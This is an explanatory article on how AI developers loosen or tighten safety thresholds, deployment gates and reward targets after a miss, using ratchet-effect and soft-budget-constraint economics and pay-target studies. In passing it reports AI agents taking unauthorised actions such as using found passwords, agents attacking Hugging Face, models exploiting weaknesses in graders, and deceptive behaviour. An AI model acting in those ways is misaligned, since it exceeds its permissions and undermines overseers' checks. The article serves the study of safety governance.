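# Resetting safety thresholds and reward targets after they are missed in AI development

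## What it means to reset a threshold, a target or a gate

Companies that develop advanced AI models set standards for them before knowing how the models will turn out. Some are safety standards, which set how capable a model may become before the company must guard it more closely, or how often it may misbehave before the company refuses to release it. Others are used in training, where a score determines which behaviour the training process strengthens. When a model or a team misses a standard, the company sometimes changes it. The change may fix something that was wrong from the start, but it may also lead the company to set the next standard lower and people to take less care to meet it.

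### Thresholds, gates and reward targets

A *threshold* is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will do something, such as add safeguards or stop. Developers publish their thresholds in *safety frameworks*, which also describe their tests and safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

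An *if-then commitment* is a promise that ties a threshold to an action. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Its main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). These two conditions are the *required safeguards*, and a developer that cannot meet them should not even keep the model.

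Crossing a threshold is a *miss* only if the model reaches it before the safeguards are ready. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

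A *deployment gate* blocks the next step after a bad result, whether that step is release, wider use inside the company or further training. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before broader internal deployment (alignment is, roughly, how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. Gates can also come earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

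In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *reward target* is the score or condition that earns the reward. For example, a coding model might be rewarded for writing a program that passes all ten of its tests. If the model almost never passes all ten, the team might start rewarding programs that pass eight. Unlike a gate, a reward target directly changes the model's behaviour, and the model may learn to do whatever earns the reward, whether or not the team intended it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's alignment work that August included efforts to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders.

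Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" leave a lot to judgement, so a developer can loosen a standard by interpreting it more generously, without changing the text in a way outsiders could notice. Deciding whether a threshold has been met can also be a matter of judgement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. The company did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

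### A gate at 2%

In an invented example, a developer has built an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with some independence. Before release, the developer audits 1,000 of the agent's tasks and counts those in which it did something unauthorised, such as using a password it came across. The gate allows at most 20, or 2%, but the developer finds 31, or 3.1%. Bad luck is a poor explanation because, if the tasks are independent, a model whose true rate was exactly 2% would reach 31 or more in only about one audit in 80.

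The developer has at least six ways to respond.

| Response | What happens to the model | What happens to the written standard | Reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model | It stays in the laboratory | Nothing | No |
| Fix it and test again | It goes out if a new audit finds 20 or fewer | Nothing | No |
| Grant a waiver | It goes out at 3.1% | Nothing; the exception covers this model only | No |
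| Change the measure | It goes out if the new count is 20 or fewer | The limit is still 2%, but 2% of something else | Yes |
| Raise the limit to 3.5% | It goes out with four tasks to spare | The limit moves from 20 tasks to 35 | Yes |
| Keep the limit, drop its consequence | It goes out at 3.1% | The 2% becomes a figure to report | Yes |

A *reset* is any change a developer makes to a standard's level, measure, scope or consequence in response to a miss. Raising the limit is the obvious example, but changing the measure is harder to spot. Suppose the developer decides to count only unauthorised actions that left a lasting effect, and 14 of the 31 left none. The score falls to 17, or 1.7%, and the model passes the unchanged 2% gate. The developer could get the same result by changing the scope, for example by ruling that the gate covers only agents with internet access, which this agent lacks.

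Dropping the consequence leaves the most respectable-looking document, since the 2% is still written there, but the gate no longer stops anything. The nearest real parallel is from February 2026, when Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research.

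The simplest response is to hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Fixing the model and testing it again also leaves the standard unchanged, although a developer that repeats a test often enough may pass by luck. A waiver is not a reset, because the written limit stays at 20, but it releases the same model that raising the limit to 35 would have. The difference is that the next model still has to meet the limit of 20.

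Many changes to standards are not resets. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, so revision itself is normal. A developer can also plan an adjustment and tie it to something other than a failed test. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could move as confidence in safety techniques grows. Someone would still have to judge when confidence had grown enough, but the limits could move without a model first failing a test.

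A reset can make a standard easier to satisfy (a *loosening*) or harder (a *tightening*). After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the security requirements for its research environments. Help Net Security reported that this took substantial engineering work and delayed OpenAI's research.

### Correcting a standard or weakening it

A loosened limit looks the same on paper whether the old limit was a mistake or merely an inconvenience. Three questions help to tell which it was:

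- Would the developer have made the change had the model passed?
- Does the change rest on evidence other than the miss?
- Does it apply to the model that missed?

In a clear correction the answers are yes, yes and no. In a clear weakening they are no, no and yes.

The first question helps reveal motive without anyone having to guess what the developer was thinking. The second matters because a score of 3.1% is evidence about the model, and at best weak evidence about how much unauthorised action a developer can safely tolerate. The third is about who gains from the change. A developer that changes the rule for future models but still holds back the one that failed has given up the immediate benefit, which makes its reasons easier to believe.

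In a clear case of correction, outside reviewers have been checking the developer's grader for some months against logs from five earlier models, all of which passed. They find that the grader flags agents for reading a shared settings file that they have permission to read. The developer had planned to fix this rule at its next quarterly review. The 3.1% result changes only the date of the fix. The developer brings it forward, applies it from the next model onwards, and holds the current model until its count under the old rule falls to 20.

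In the clear case of weakening, management raises the limit from 2% to 3.5% a week after the audit, with a launch date already public, and releases the model. Nobody has done any new work on how much harm unauthorised actions cause. The only argument for the new limit is that 2% proved unrealistic, and the only evidence for that is the count of 31.

Now suppose that the grader is faulty and nobody knows it until the model fails. The team reads the logs of the 31 flagged tasks and finds that in 14 of them the agent did something its permissions allowed. The corrected count is 17, and the developer wants to release the model. The answer to the first question is no, because nobody would have opened the logs if the model had scored 19. The answer to the second is yes, because anyone can compare the permissions with the logs without knowing the score. The answer to the third counts against the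 developer, because the recount allows the release of the model that failed. Two of the three answers suggest a weakening, but the 14 flags were wrong and it would make no sense to keep counting them.

The problem is that the developer looked for grading mistakes only in the 31 tasks where finding one would help its case, and not in the 969 where finding one would hurt it. If a check of those 969 showed that the grader had missed an unauthorised action in one task out of a hundred, the count would rise from 17 to about 27, and the model would still fail. The Carnegie Endowment describes errors in both directions in tests of dangerous capabilities. A model may appear to lack an ability that better prompting would have brought out, or appear to have one because it memorised similar tasks. A developer has good grounds to say it is correcting the test if it looks for both kinds of error and rescores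 its earlier models with the repaired grader. Removing only the flags that hurt its case is not yet enough, even though each removal is right.

Honest corrections are probably closer to this hard case than to the clean one, because failures prompt people to read logs. So a "no" to the first question cannot settle the matter by itself. The judgment then depends more on the second question and on how the developer looked for its evidence.

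Tightenings tend to fail the first question too, but this is not a problem. The questions guard against the developer's own interest in a pass, and a developer that makes its gate harder after a miss is acting against that interest. The new limit may still be a bad one for other reasons. Actual records are less clear-cut than these cases. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal that the company retired eighteen days after its target date, to spend more time considering which goals do most for alignment. In the same entry, the company says it no longer routinely runs one of the promised checks, which had found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, and admits that another part of the work was less extensive than intended.

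### Two senses of "ratchet"

Economists use *target ratcheting* to mean setting the next target from the last result, so that targets rise after good results. The name comes from the ratchet, a wheel that can turn only one way. For example, if a salesperson with a target of 100 sells 120, next year's target is 120. The *ratchet effect* is the loss of effort that follows when people expect today's result to set tomorrow's target. A salesperson who expects this stops at 105 instead of selling 120.

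The worry about AI standards is the opposite, that they will fall after bad results. The developer in the example raises its limit to 3.5% after a score of 3.1%. The next model scores 1.8%, but the developer doesn't lower the limit again. The one after that scores 3.8%. If the developer loosens the limit again, it starts from 3.5% and no longer considers the original 2%. *Downward drift* is the gradual fall of a standard that a developer loosens after misses and does not restore after passes. If the developer returned the limit to 2% after each pass, the standard would fluctuate but not keep falling.

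In both senses, results affect later standards, and people who see this adjust their behavior. A salesperson who expects strong sales to raise the target holds back, and a team that expects a looser limit has less reason to fix its agent before the audit.

Standards that nobody wrote down can drift as well. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now done this or come close, and that developers should act as though they had made the promise. The exercise is weakened by hindsight, since anyone who writes a 2020 commitment today already knows which conditions models have met. But it can still reveal a fall in expectations that a comparison of published frameworks would miss, because no framework existed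 to record the starting point.

### The claim about later standards and behaviour

The question can now be stated as a testable claim that when a developer loosens a standard after a miss, later standards end up lower, and later behaviour less careful, than if the developer had kept the standard and dealt with the model instead. "Later standards" includes the next limit, the next measure, and the odds that the next miss will also lead to a loosening. "Later behaviour" includes how much effort people make before a test and, where the standard is a reward target, what the model learns to do.

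A 3.5% limit is laxer than a 2% limit, but that difference alone is not evidence of drift. The claim of drift requires that the looser limit affect what happens at the next gate, with the next model. The limit and the team's effort can also change separately. A team might work just as hard under the new limit, or it might stop trying under a limit that never changed because repeated waivers have led it to expect another.

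Holding a limit has drawbacks too, and the comparison has to include them. If 14 of every 31 flags are false, engineers will learn to ignore the gate's flags, and they may start to ignore flags from gates that work. Keeping a bad limit for long enough could therefore cause the carelessness it was meant to prevent.

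## How targets based on past results change effort

The idea of the ratchet effect comes from the study of Soviet planning. After a factory had a good year, planners raised its target, a policy of "planning from the achieved level". According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, they did not give the factory more materials to match, so beating this year's target made next year's bonus harder to earn. Managers protected themselves by over-ordering supplies.

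In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) gives a model of the manager's problem that can be solved by hand. The same algebra applies whether good results raise targets or bad results lower them, although the model is usually read as an account of the first case.

### Weitzman's model

Each year an enterprise gains an amount b for every unit by which its result beats its target, and loses b for every unit by which it falls short. The planner then moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap:

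- pay this year = b × (result − target)
- next target = this target + λ × (result − target)

With λ at 0 the target never moves, and with λ at 1 the next target equals the last result.

Suppose a manager produces one extra unit this year and then goes back to normal. Pay rises by b at once. Next year the target is higher by λ, which costs the manager λb. The year after that, the target is still too high, but less so: the normal result fell short of the raised target, so the planner took back a fraction λ of the increase and left λ(1 − λ). The year after, λ(1 − λ)² remains, and so on. If the interest rate is r, a dollar k years away is worth 1/(1 + r)^k today, and the future costs add up to

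b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × λ/(r + λ).

Subtracting this from the b earned at the start leaves **b × r/(r + λ)**, which is what the extra unit is really worth.

If b = $100, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, an extra unit of output earns the manager $100 now but costs, in today's money, about $45 next year, $21 the year after, then $9, $4 and smaller amounts. These costs total $83, so the manager keeps $17, or one sixth of the advertised incentive. Without discounting, the later target increases would add up to exactly one unit and cancel the whole bonus, so the $17 comes entirely from being paid before the costs arrive.

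The strength of the incentive therefore depends heavily on how often targets are reviewed. If the planner revises the target every month, r per period is about 0.008 and less than 2% of the incentive survives. If the planner revises it every five years, r is about 0.61 and more than half survives. Weitzman made the same point in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) about a Soviet reform meant to fix targets and bonus rates for a whole five-year plan. The reform did not remove the problem, but the longer lag made it "considerably less acute".

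The one-sixth figure also depends on each raised target raising the ones after it. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a simpler model in which a goal depends on last period's sales but not on earlier sales. Selling an extra unit then raises the salesperson's goal for only one period, and with the same numbers about 55% of the incentive remains. A λ of 0.5 is plausible, though, since the supervisors studied in the paper, at a Chilean drinks company, averaged 0.62 on a similar measure.

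### The same formula for a miss

If the result falls one unit short, the manager loses $100 this year, but the target is half a unit lower next year than it would have been, a quarter of a unit lower the year after, and so on. These easier targets are worth b × λ/(r + λ), or $83, to the manager, so the miss costs $17 overall.

This can matter even when nobody plans to fail. Suppose a manager would pay $40 to skip the extra work needed to avoid a miss, and the written penalty for a miss is $100 under both a fixed target and the moving one. Under the fixed target, avoiding the miss saves the manager $100, so the work is worth doing. Under the moving target, it saves only $17, so a manager who works this out will skip it.

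Weitzman adds in his 1976 paper that a target set too high may tempt enterprises "to fail badly". The linear formula doesn't show why, since each further unit of shortfall reduces the bonus by the same amount. The temptation can arise when the bonus depends only on reaching the target. Once the target is out of reach, a narrow miss and a wide one pay the same this year, but the wide one brings an easier target next year. A deployment gate is also pass-or-fail. In the invented example of the 2% gate, 21 unauthorised actions and 31 would both block deployment, but a developer that bases its next limit on the last result will set a looser one after 31.

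In the examples so far, the target rose again when results recovered. If the target can only move down, the refund is larger. Suppose the target drops by half a unit and stays there. The manager then gains $50 every year, which at 10% interest is worth $500 today, or five times the $100 penalty. Later misses would reduce this gain, because each one pulls the target towards the result wherever the target started. But even if every second later result is a miss, the refund is about $143, which is still more than the penalty, so a miss can be profitable under this kind of rule.

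*Target ratcheting* (2015) describes how company budget targets usually go up after a manager beats them but do not come down after a manager misses them.

### Downward drift without scheming

If results depend partly on luck, a one-way rule lowers a standard even when everybody works as hard as before and nobody thinks about the next target.

If results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the target starts at their average, half of the results will miss it, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. The expected shortfall across all results is therefore 0.4 standard deviations. If the target falls by a fraction λ of each miss but does not change after a success, its expected fall in the first round is λ × 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.2 with λ = 0.5. If the target also rose by the same fraction of the amount by which each success exceeded it, the expected change would be zero.

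The fall slows because a lower target is harder to miss. When the target stands d standard deviations below the average result, the expected shortfall is φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d)), where φ is the height of the bell curve at d and Φ the share of the curve to the left of d. At d = 0 this gives the 0.4. At d = 0.2 it gives 0.31, and half of that is a second fall of 0.15. Repeating the step gives the following path, in standard deviations:

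| Round | Expected fall | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The calculation tracks only the average target and leaves out the spread around it, so it slightly understates the fall. The exact figure for the second round is 0.16.

For the gate at 20 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation is about 4.4 tasks. If every model's true rate is 2%, ten audits under this rule would raise the limit modestly, from 20 to about 24. A developer that resets the limit all the way to each failing result (λ = 1) always ends up using its worst result so far as the limit, which after ten audits would be about 27 on average. The developer in the example raised the limit by 15 tasks after missing it by 11, so its λ was almost 1.4.

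These figures assume that the true rate stays at 2% while the limit rises. If teams let their models get worse until the average result matches the new limit, each round is like the first and the drift does not slow. Ten audits with λ = 0.5 would then take the limit to about 30. Most of the danger in a one-way rule therefore comes from how people respond to it, and much less comes from chance.

### What private information adds

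Weitzman's planner follows a formula that the enterprise knows. The ratchet effect also appears in later models, where the planner has no formula and does whatever seems best each year, given what it learned from the last result.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a firm with either high or low productivity, which only the firm knows. A planner offers the firm a bonus scheme, observes its output, and then offers a second scheme. A planner who was sure that the firm was productive would set terms that left it no surplus, but one who thinks it is probably unproductive has to offer easier terms, under which a productive firm does very well. A productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less in the first period and pass for an unproductive one. The planner can sometimes get it to reveal its productivity, but may need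 to offer a larger first-period bonus than would otherwise make sense.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allow for a whole range of abilities. A regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods and sees what the project costs, but can't tell whether a low cost came from efficiency or hard work. Their first main result is that no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is. A firm that reveals itself fully earns nothing extra in the second period, because the regulator then knows exactly how little it needs. If it imitates a slightly less efficient firm, it loses very little in the first period, because its original choice was already the best available, and it gains in the second. Halving the gap between its real and pretended efficiency halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so the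 gain exceeds the loss when the gap is small enough.

If the regulator could make a binding promise at the start, its best policy would be to offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole think such promises are often impossible, for example because one government cannot bind the next.

For a developer, this means a series of resets could do harm even if each was reasonable on the evidence available. A team that expects the developer to adjust the limit to its results has less reason to show what it can do. If the result is then 3.1%, the developer can't tell whether the team could not do better or saw no point in trying. Earlier resets would therefore have made the evidence for the next one less reliable.

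The developer could reward good results more heavily. In Weitzman's formula, multiplying b by six would restore the original incentive. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) reports that Lazear argued in 1986 that steep incentives could overcome the ratchet effect, but that Gibbons showed a year later that this relied on an unstated long-term commitment. The commitment matters because an employer who pays six times the rate to find out what a worker can do will want to cut the rate once the worker has shown it.

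In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) study an employer with several workers who can all see when a contract has changed. If the employer breaks a promise to one of them, the others stop revealing anything, and the prospect of losing that information can be enough to keep the promise credible. When the players are patient, the workers either never reveal their abilities or reveal them one after another until all are known. A developer whose teams can see how it treated the last miss faces a similar risk that they will stop sharing information if it breaks a promise.

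### Expected rescue and bad projects

The models so far concern how hard people work on a project they already have, but an expected reset may also affect which projects they start. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the underlying problem the *soft budget constraint*, under which state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year without closing. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who explains that such firms barely responded to prices and kept demanding more inputs, which caused general shortage.

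Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show how this can happen with a lender who cares only about getting money back. In an invented example, a bad project needs $10 million to start, turns out to need another $10 million, and then returns $15 million. No lender who knew this would fund it, because it loses $5 million. But the lender can't tell good projects from bad ones at the start. By the time the lender finds out, the first $10 million is gone, and lending another $10 million will bring in $15 million, so the lender pays. An entrepreneur who enjoys running the project foresees this and applies for the loan.

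The lender would have been better off if it could have committed in advance to refusing, because the bad projects would not have come forward. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that spreading credit among many lenders makes a refusal believable, though they also think it favours quick returns too much. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) compare the problem with other cases of time inconsistency, in which a promise that was best when made stops being attractive later.

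This applies closely to a gate that comes after training. By the time a model fails its audit, the developer has already paid for the training run, and releasing the model costs little compared with the revenue it would bring. A developer that would never have approved a model with a 3.1% rate at the planning stage may still release one it has already built. Teams that expect this can choose a riskier design at the start or put off the safety work. They may still work hard on the model, so a manager who looked only for low effort would miss the effect.

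### When past results should count

A standard that ignores everything the developer has learned is also bad. Bojilov and colleagues call a promise never to use past results unrealistic. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by Holmström that the revisable targets in the new Soviet scheme generally did better than fixed ones, provided the planner commits to the revision procedure beforehand. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, find that managers understate their capacity only under certain conditions, and that a planner can use a ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing. *The Ratchet Effect*, based on nine years of surveys, found that managers' targets rose after good performance but felt easier to meet, especially where long-term commitments were more credible.

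In standard statistics, how far one result should move an estimate depends on how uncertain the estimate was and how noisy the result is. If the estimate and the result have the same standard deviation, the result should get a weight of one half. If the result's standard deviation is three times as large, its weight falls to one tenth. Updating is therefore most useful when little is known about a new task and a single result is fairly reliable, and least useful when one odd result follows a long record.

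Using results that the team can't influence also helps. IESE Business School describes a study of 376 branches of a travel company, in which the performance of similar branches helped managers judge whether a change was temporary or lasting. Comparing teams also weakens the ratchet. If a target follows the average of ten teams, one team's extra unit moves its own target only a tenth as much, and with the earlier numbers the team keeps 92% of the incentive instead of 17%.

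Another option is for planners to ask an enterprise how much it can produce before the result comes in. Under the reform that Weitzman analysed in 1976, an enterprise chose its own target and, at least within a single plan, earned the most by choosing the amount it could actually produce. For example, it might earn $10 for each unit it adds to the planners' tentative target and $7 for each unit it delivers above its own target, and lose $13 for each unit it falls short. If the tentative target is 90 and the enterprise can make exactly 100 units, it earns an extra $100 by declaring 100. If it declares 90 and delivers 100, it earns $70. If it declares 110 and delivers 100, it gains $200 and loses $130, which also leaves it with $70.

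All these arguments concern targets that are supposed to reflect what people can achieve, whereas a limit on unauthorised actions is supposed to reflect how much harm is tolerable. A developer can learn from past results how noisy its audit is, how long a fix takes and whether a promised date was realistic, and it makes sense to revise those estimates and dates after a miss. But a miss isn't a reason to change the limit itself unless the developer has also learned something about harm from it.

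### From factories to AI developers

A safety team has no bonus formula, such as $100 for each unauthorised action that an agent doesn't take, and a comfortable pass usually brings no more reward than a narrow one. The dollar figures therefore don't carry over, and the $500 gain from a one-way rule is certainly too high for a gate with no extra reward for a wide margin. But a miss still causes delay, extra work and embarrassment, and a looser limit makes the next delay less likely, which is enough for the effect to run in the same direction.

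Staff turnover weakens the effect on individuals. The formula assumes a manager who stays forever. If an engineer has a 30% chance of leaving each year, the expected refund on a miss falls from 83% to about 47%, because someone else may benefit from the easier target. Laffont and Tirole point out that people try to prove their ability where a competitive market pays for past performance. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in experiments that competition almost eliminated the ratchet effect. AI researchers with other job offers are therefore unlikely to hide their talent to get an easier gate. The company stays, so it keeps the whole benefit of a looser standard.

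The largest difference is that the planner and the factory were separate parties with opposed interests, while an AI developer sets its own limits and gains from passing them. It doesn't need to fail on purpose to get a lower target, because it can lower the target itself. A similar conflict may arise inside the company if a safety group sets the limit and a product group has to meet it. The product group would then have reason to argue that 2% is unattainable, as Soviet managers argued for low quotas. For the company as a whole, the soft budget constraint is a better comparison. Dewatripont and Maskin's lender loses money on a bad project, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company, so the developer has even less reason to refuse to loosen the limit.

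## What the evidence from pay shows

The formulas show how an expected reset could reduce effort, but real managers may not move targets as the formulas assume, and their staff may not notice when they do. Economists have tested both points mostly with data on pay, because companies record the target, the result and the money that depends on the gap between them. Most of this research concerns targets that rise after success, but some looks at what companies do after a failure, which is closer to what an AI developer faces when its model has missed a safety threshold.

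### How far targets fall after a miss

Weitzman's formula moves a target by the same fraction of the gap between result and target after a good year as after a bad one. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, checked whether a real company did this, using 1,105 yearly records from 2002 to 2006 for the 376 branches of the travel company mentioned earlier. Regional directors set each branch's sales target without a formula, after negotiating with its manager. The next target was 0.96% higher for each percentage point by which a branch beat its target, but only 0.33% lower for each point by which it fell short. These estimates allow for general growth, changes in staff and changes in local competition.

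A branch that beat its target by 10% one year and missed it by 10% the next would therefore end up with a target about 6% higher than the one it started with.

The size of the difference depends on how it is calculated. In euros instead of percentages, each euro above target raised the next target by 57 cents and each euro below lowered it by 43 cents, a difference that chance could explain. In euros per employee, the figures were 39 and 16 cents, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

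The directors also seem to have considered how hard a target had been, judging by the results of other branches in the region. For targets of middling difficulty, beating the target by a point raised the next one by 0.68%, and missing it by a point lowered the next one by the same amount. The easiest targets went up more readily than they came down, and the very hardest came down more readily than they went up. So a miss counted for more when other branches' results suggested that the target had been unreasonable. Aranda and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of targets, but the directors did tell them in interviews that they compared branches. A developer that loosened a limit only on evidence other than the miss would be doing something similar.

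Earlier work had found the same reluctance to lower targets. According to Aranda and colleagues, *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting* (Leone and Rock, 2002) found that budgets responded less to bad results than to good ones. It also found that managers used accounting estimates to offset temporary gains. For example, a manager having an unusually good year can raise the estimate of unpaid customer bills, which lowers that year's reported profit. This helps the manager because a lucky year would raise the target, and an ordinary year afterward would not bring it all the way back down. The manager may work just as hard and change only the profit reported to head office.

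In *Executive Bonus Target Ratcheting*, Kim and Shin (2017) used pay disclosures required by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to give the first large-sample evidence that executives' bonus targets also follow past results, and do so asymmetrically. They also found that performance relative to target was correlated from one year to the next. This suggests that targets adjust only partly to past results, since after a full adjustment, executives who beat last year's target would be no more likely than others to beat this year's.

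Some companies mostly adjust targets downward, which is the direction that matters for safety standards. Aranda and colleagues cite a survey by Indjejikian and others, which found that well-performing firms lowered earnings targets after managers missed them but rarely raised them after managers beat them. Poorly performing firms did the opposite. LSE describes what appears to be the same survey, which covered 666 entities. One explanation is that successful firms want to reward good managers by leaving them some slack. An AI developer with a good safety record could similarly reason that if such a strong team missed a limit, the limit was probably too strict. Repeated use of this reasoning would lower standards over time at the companies with the best records.

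### Whether people hold back

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and planners. The players moved only gradually towards the outcome in which productive firms pass for unproductive ones, and never fully reached it. When the experimenters increased the money at stake fivefold, more players behaved strategically from the start. Describing the game as one between planners and managers, instead of in neutral terms, also made the managers more strategic but hardly affected the students. The managers may have recognised the situation from dealing with planners in their own jobs.

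In the experiments by Charness and colleagues, competition did the most to keep workers from holding back output, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. In an experiment by Cardella and Depew, which Bojilov and colleagues summarise, people held back when their individual output was visible. When only the group's output counted, they held back only if they could talk to one another. A deployment gate scores the work of a whole team whose members talk to one another, so they could hold back in the same way.

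The largest field estimate comes from Bojilov and colleagues' study of a Chilean drinks company, where about half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. Before August 2016, supervisors in roughly half of the sales units set these goals as they saw fit, and some raised them much more than others after a good month, a practice called ratcheting. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula, which reduced ratcheting for some salespeople and increased it for others. Comparing the two groups, they estimate that cutting ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. If expectations about a safety gate work the same way, a developer would lose most by going from never resetting to sometimes resetting.

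The new formula still ratchets, because it gives weights of 25%, 15% and 10% to sales in the last three months and 50% to sales in the same month a year earlier. One extra crate sold in June therefore adds a quarter of a crate to July's goal, smaller amounts to August's and September's, and half a crate to next June's, for a total of one crate. Selling one crate fewer lowers those goals by the same amounts, so a salesperson who has a bad June gets easier goals over the next twelve months.

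Daily records from after the change show that salespeople slowed down as they neared their monthly goals. Those who had reached between 90% and 100% of the goal sold 12% less per day than those below 80%, and those just past the goal sold 18% less. Commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal, which could explain some of the slowdown among the highest sellers but poorly explains why people slowed down before reaching the goal.

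An experiment at a warehouse company found almost the opposite. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) studied 1,294 newly hired workers and randomly assigned some of them to a bonus scheme in which working faster now led to higher target speeds later. Those workers slowed down by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a model of fully rational workers predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5%. Money did motivate the workers, since output had risen by 12.5% when the company added bonuses with fixed targets to its hourly wage. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months to give people more time to learn and found a slowdown of only 1.0%.

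Most of the workers seem not to have noticed that their current performance affected their later targets. Abeler and colleagues gave people from the same warehouse an online task with the same kind of scheme and asked them how best to work under it. Only 19% mentioned this effect. In a simpler version, 44% did, and workers responded more strongly. The people who noticed the effect online had also slowed down more in the warehouse.

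Both results can be right, because the Chilean salespeople had years to learn how their goals moved and their employer faced little competition for workers. AI staff are probably closer to the salespeople in how well they understand their incentives, though they have more employers to choose from. Everyone on a team will notice when management raises a limit and releases a model that had failed, whereas a rule that moves a target speed by a few per cent is easy to overlook.

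*The Ratchet Effect*, the nine-year survey study, raises the more basic objection that the usual tests can detect a ratchet effect where there is none. Suppose a manager's unit becomes permanently better at its work, its sales rise from 100 to 120, and the company raises the target from 100 to 112. A researcher who sees the higher target may conclude that the company punished success. But if the unit can now sell 125 with no extra effort, the new target is easier to reach than the old one was. The study's finding that targets felt easier after good results fits this explanation but isn't conclusive, because success might make any target feel easier. The objection is weaker against the Chilean estimate, which is based on how sales changed when ratcheting changed, not on the movement of targets alone.

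### When people trust a target to stay put

People who set targets need not raise them after every good result if they can tell why the result was good. In *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, Bol and Lill (2015) studied banks that belonged to the same cooperative but whose boards each set targets for their own manager. They argue that some boards and managers have an unwritten agreement. The board does not raise the target after hard work or good luck, and the manager accepts a higher target, without holding back, when the bank's real capacity has grown. This agreement can last only if the board knows the cause of the result or trusts the manager's account of it.

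SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports that about 60% of the gap between result and target carried over into the next target where trust was low, compared with 27% where trust was high. After managers met their yearly target, their performance fell to 87% of the previous quarter's where trust was low and rose to 102% where it was high. By Weitzman's formula, with 10% interest, 14% of the incentive would survive at the low-trust rate of ratcheting and 27% at the high-trust rate. The direction of cause is uncertain, since managers may trust a board because it has treated them fairly, and boards may trust managers who keep performing.

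A similar agreement could restrain resets after a miss. The team would accept that the limit stays the same after bad luck or poor work, and management would correct it when someone showed it was wrong. But the two sides would need to agree on what caused the miss, and a safety team's managers often want the release as much as the team does. When they do, trust between the two sides wouldn't protect the limit.

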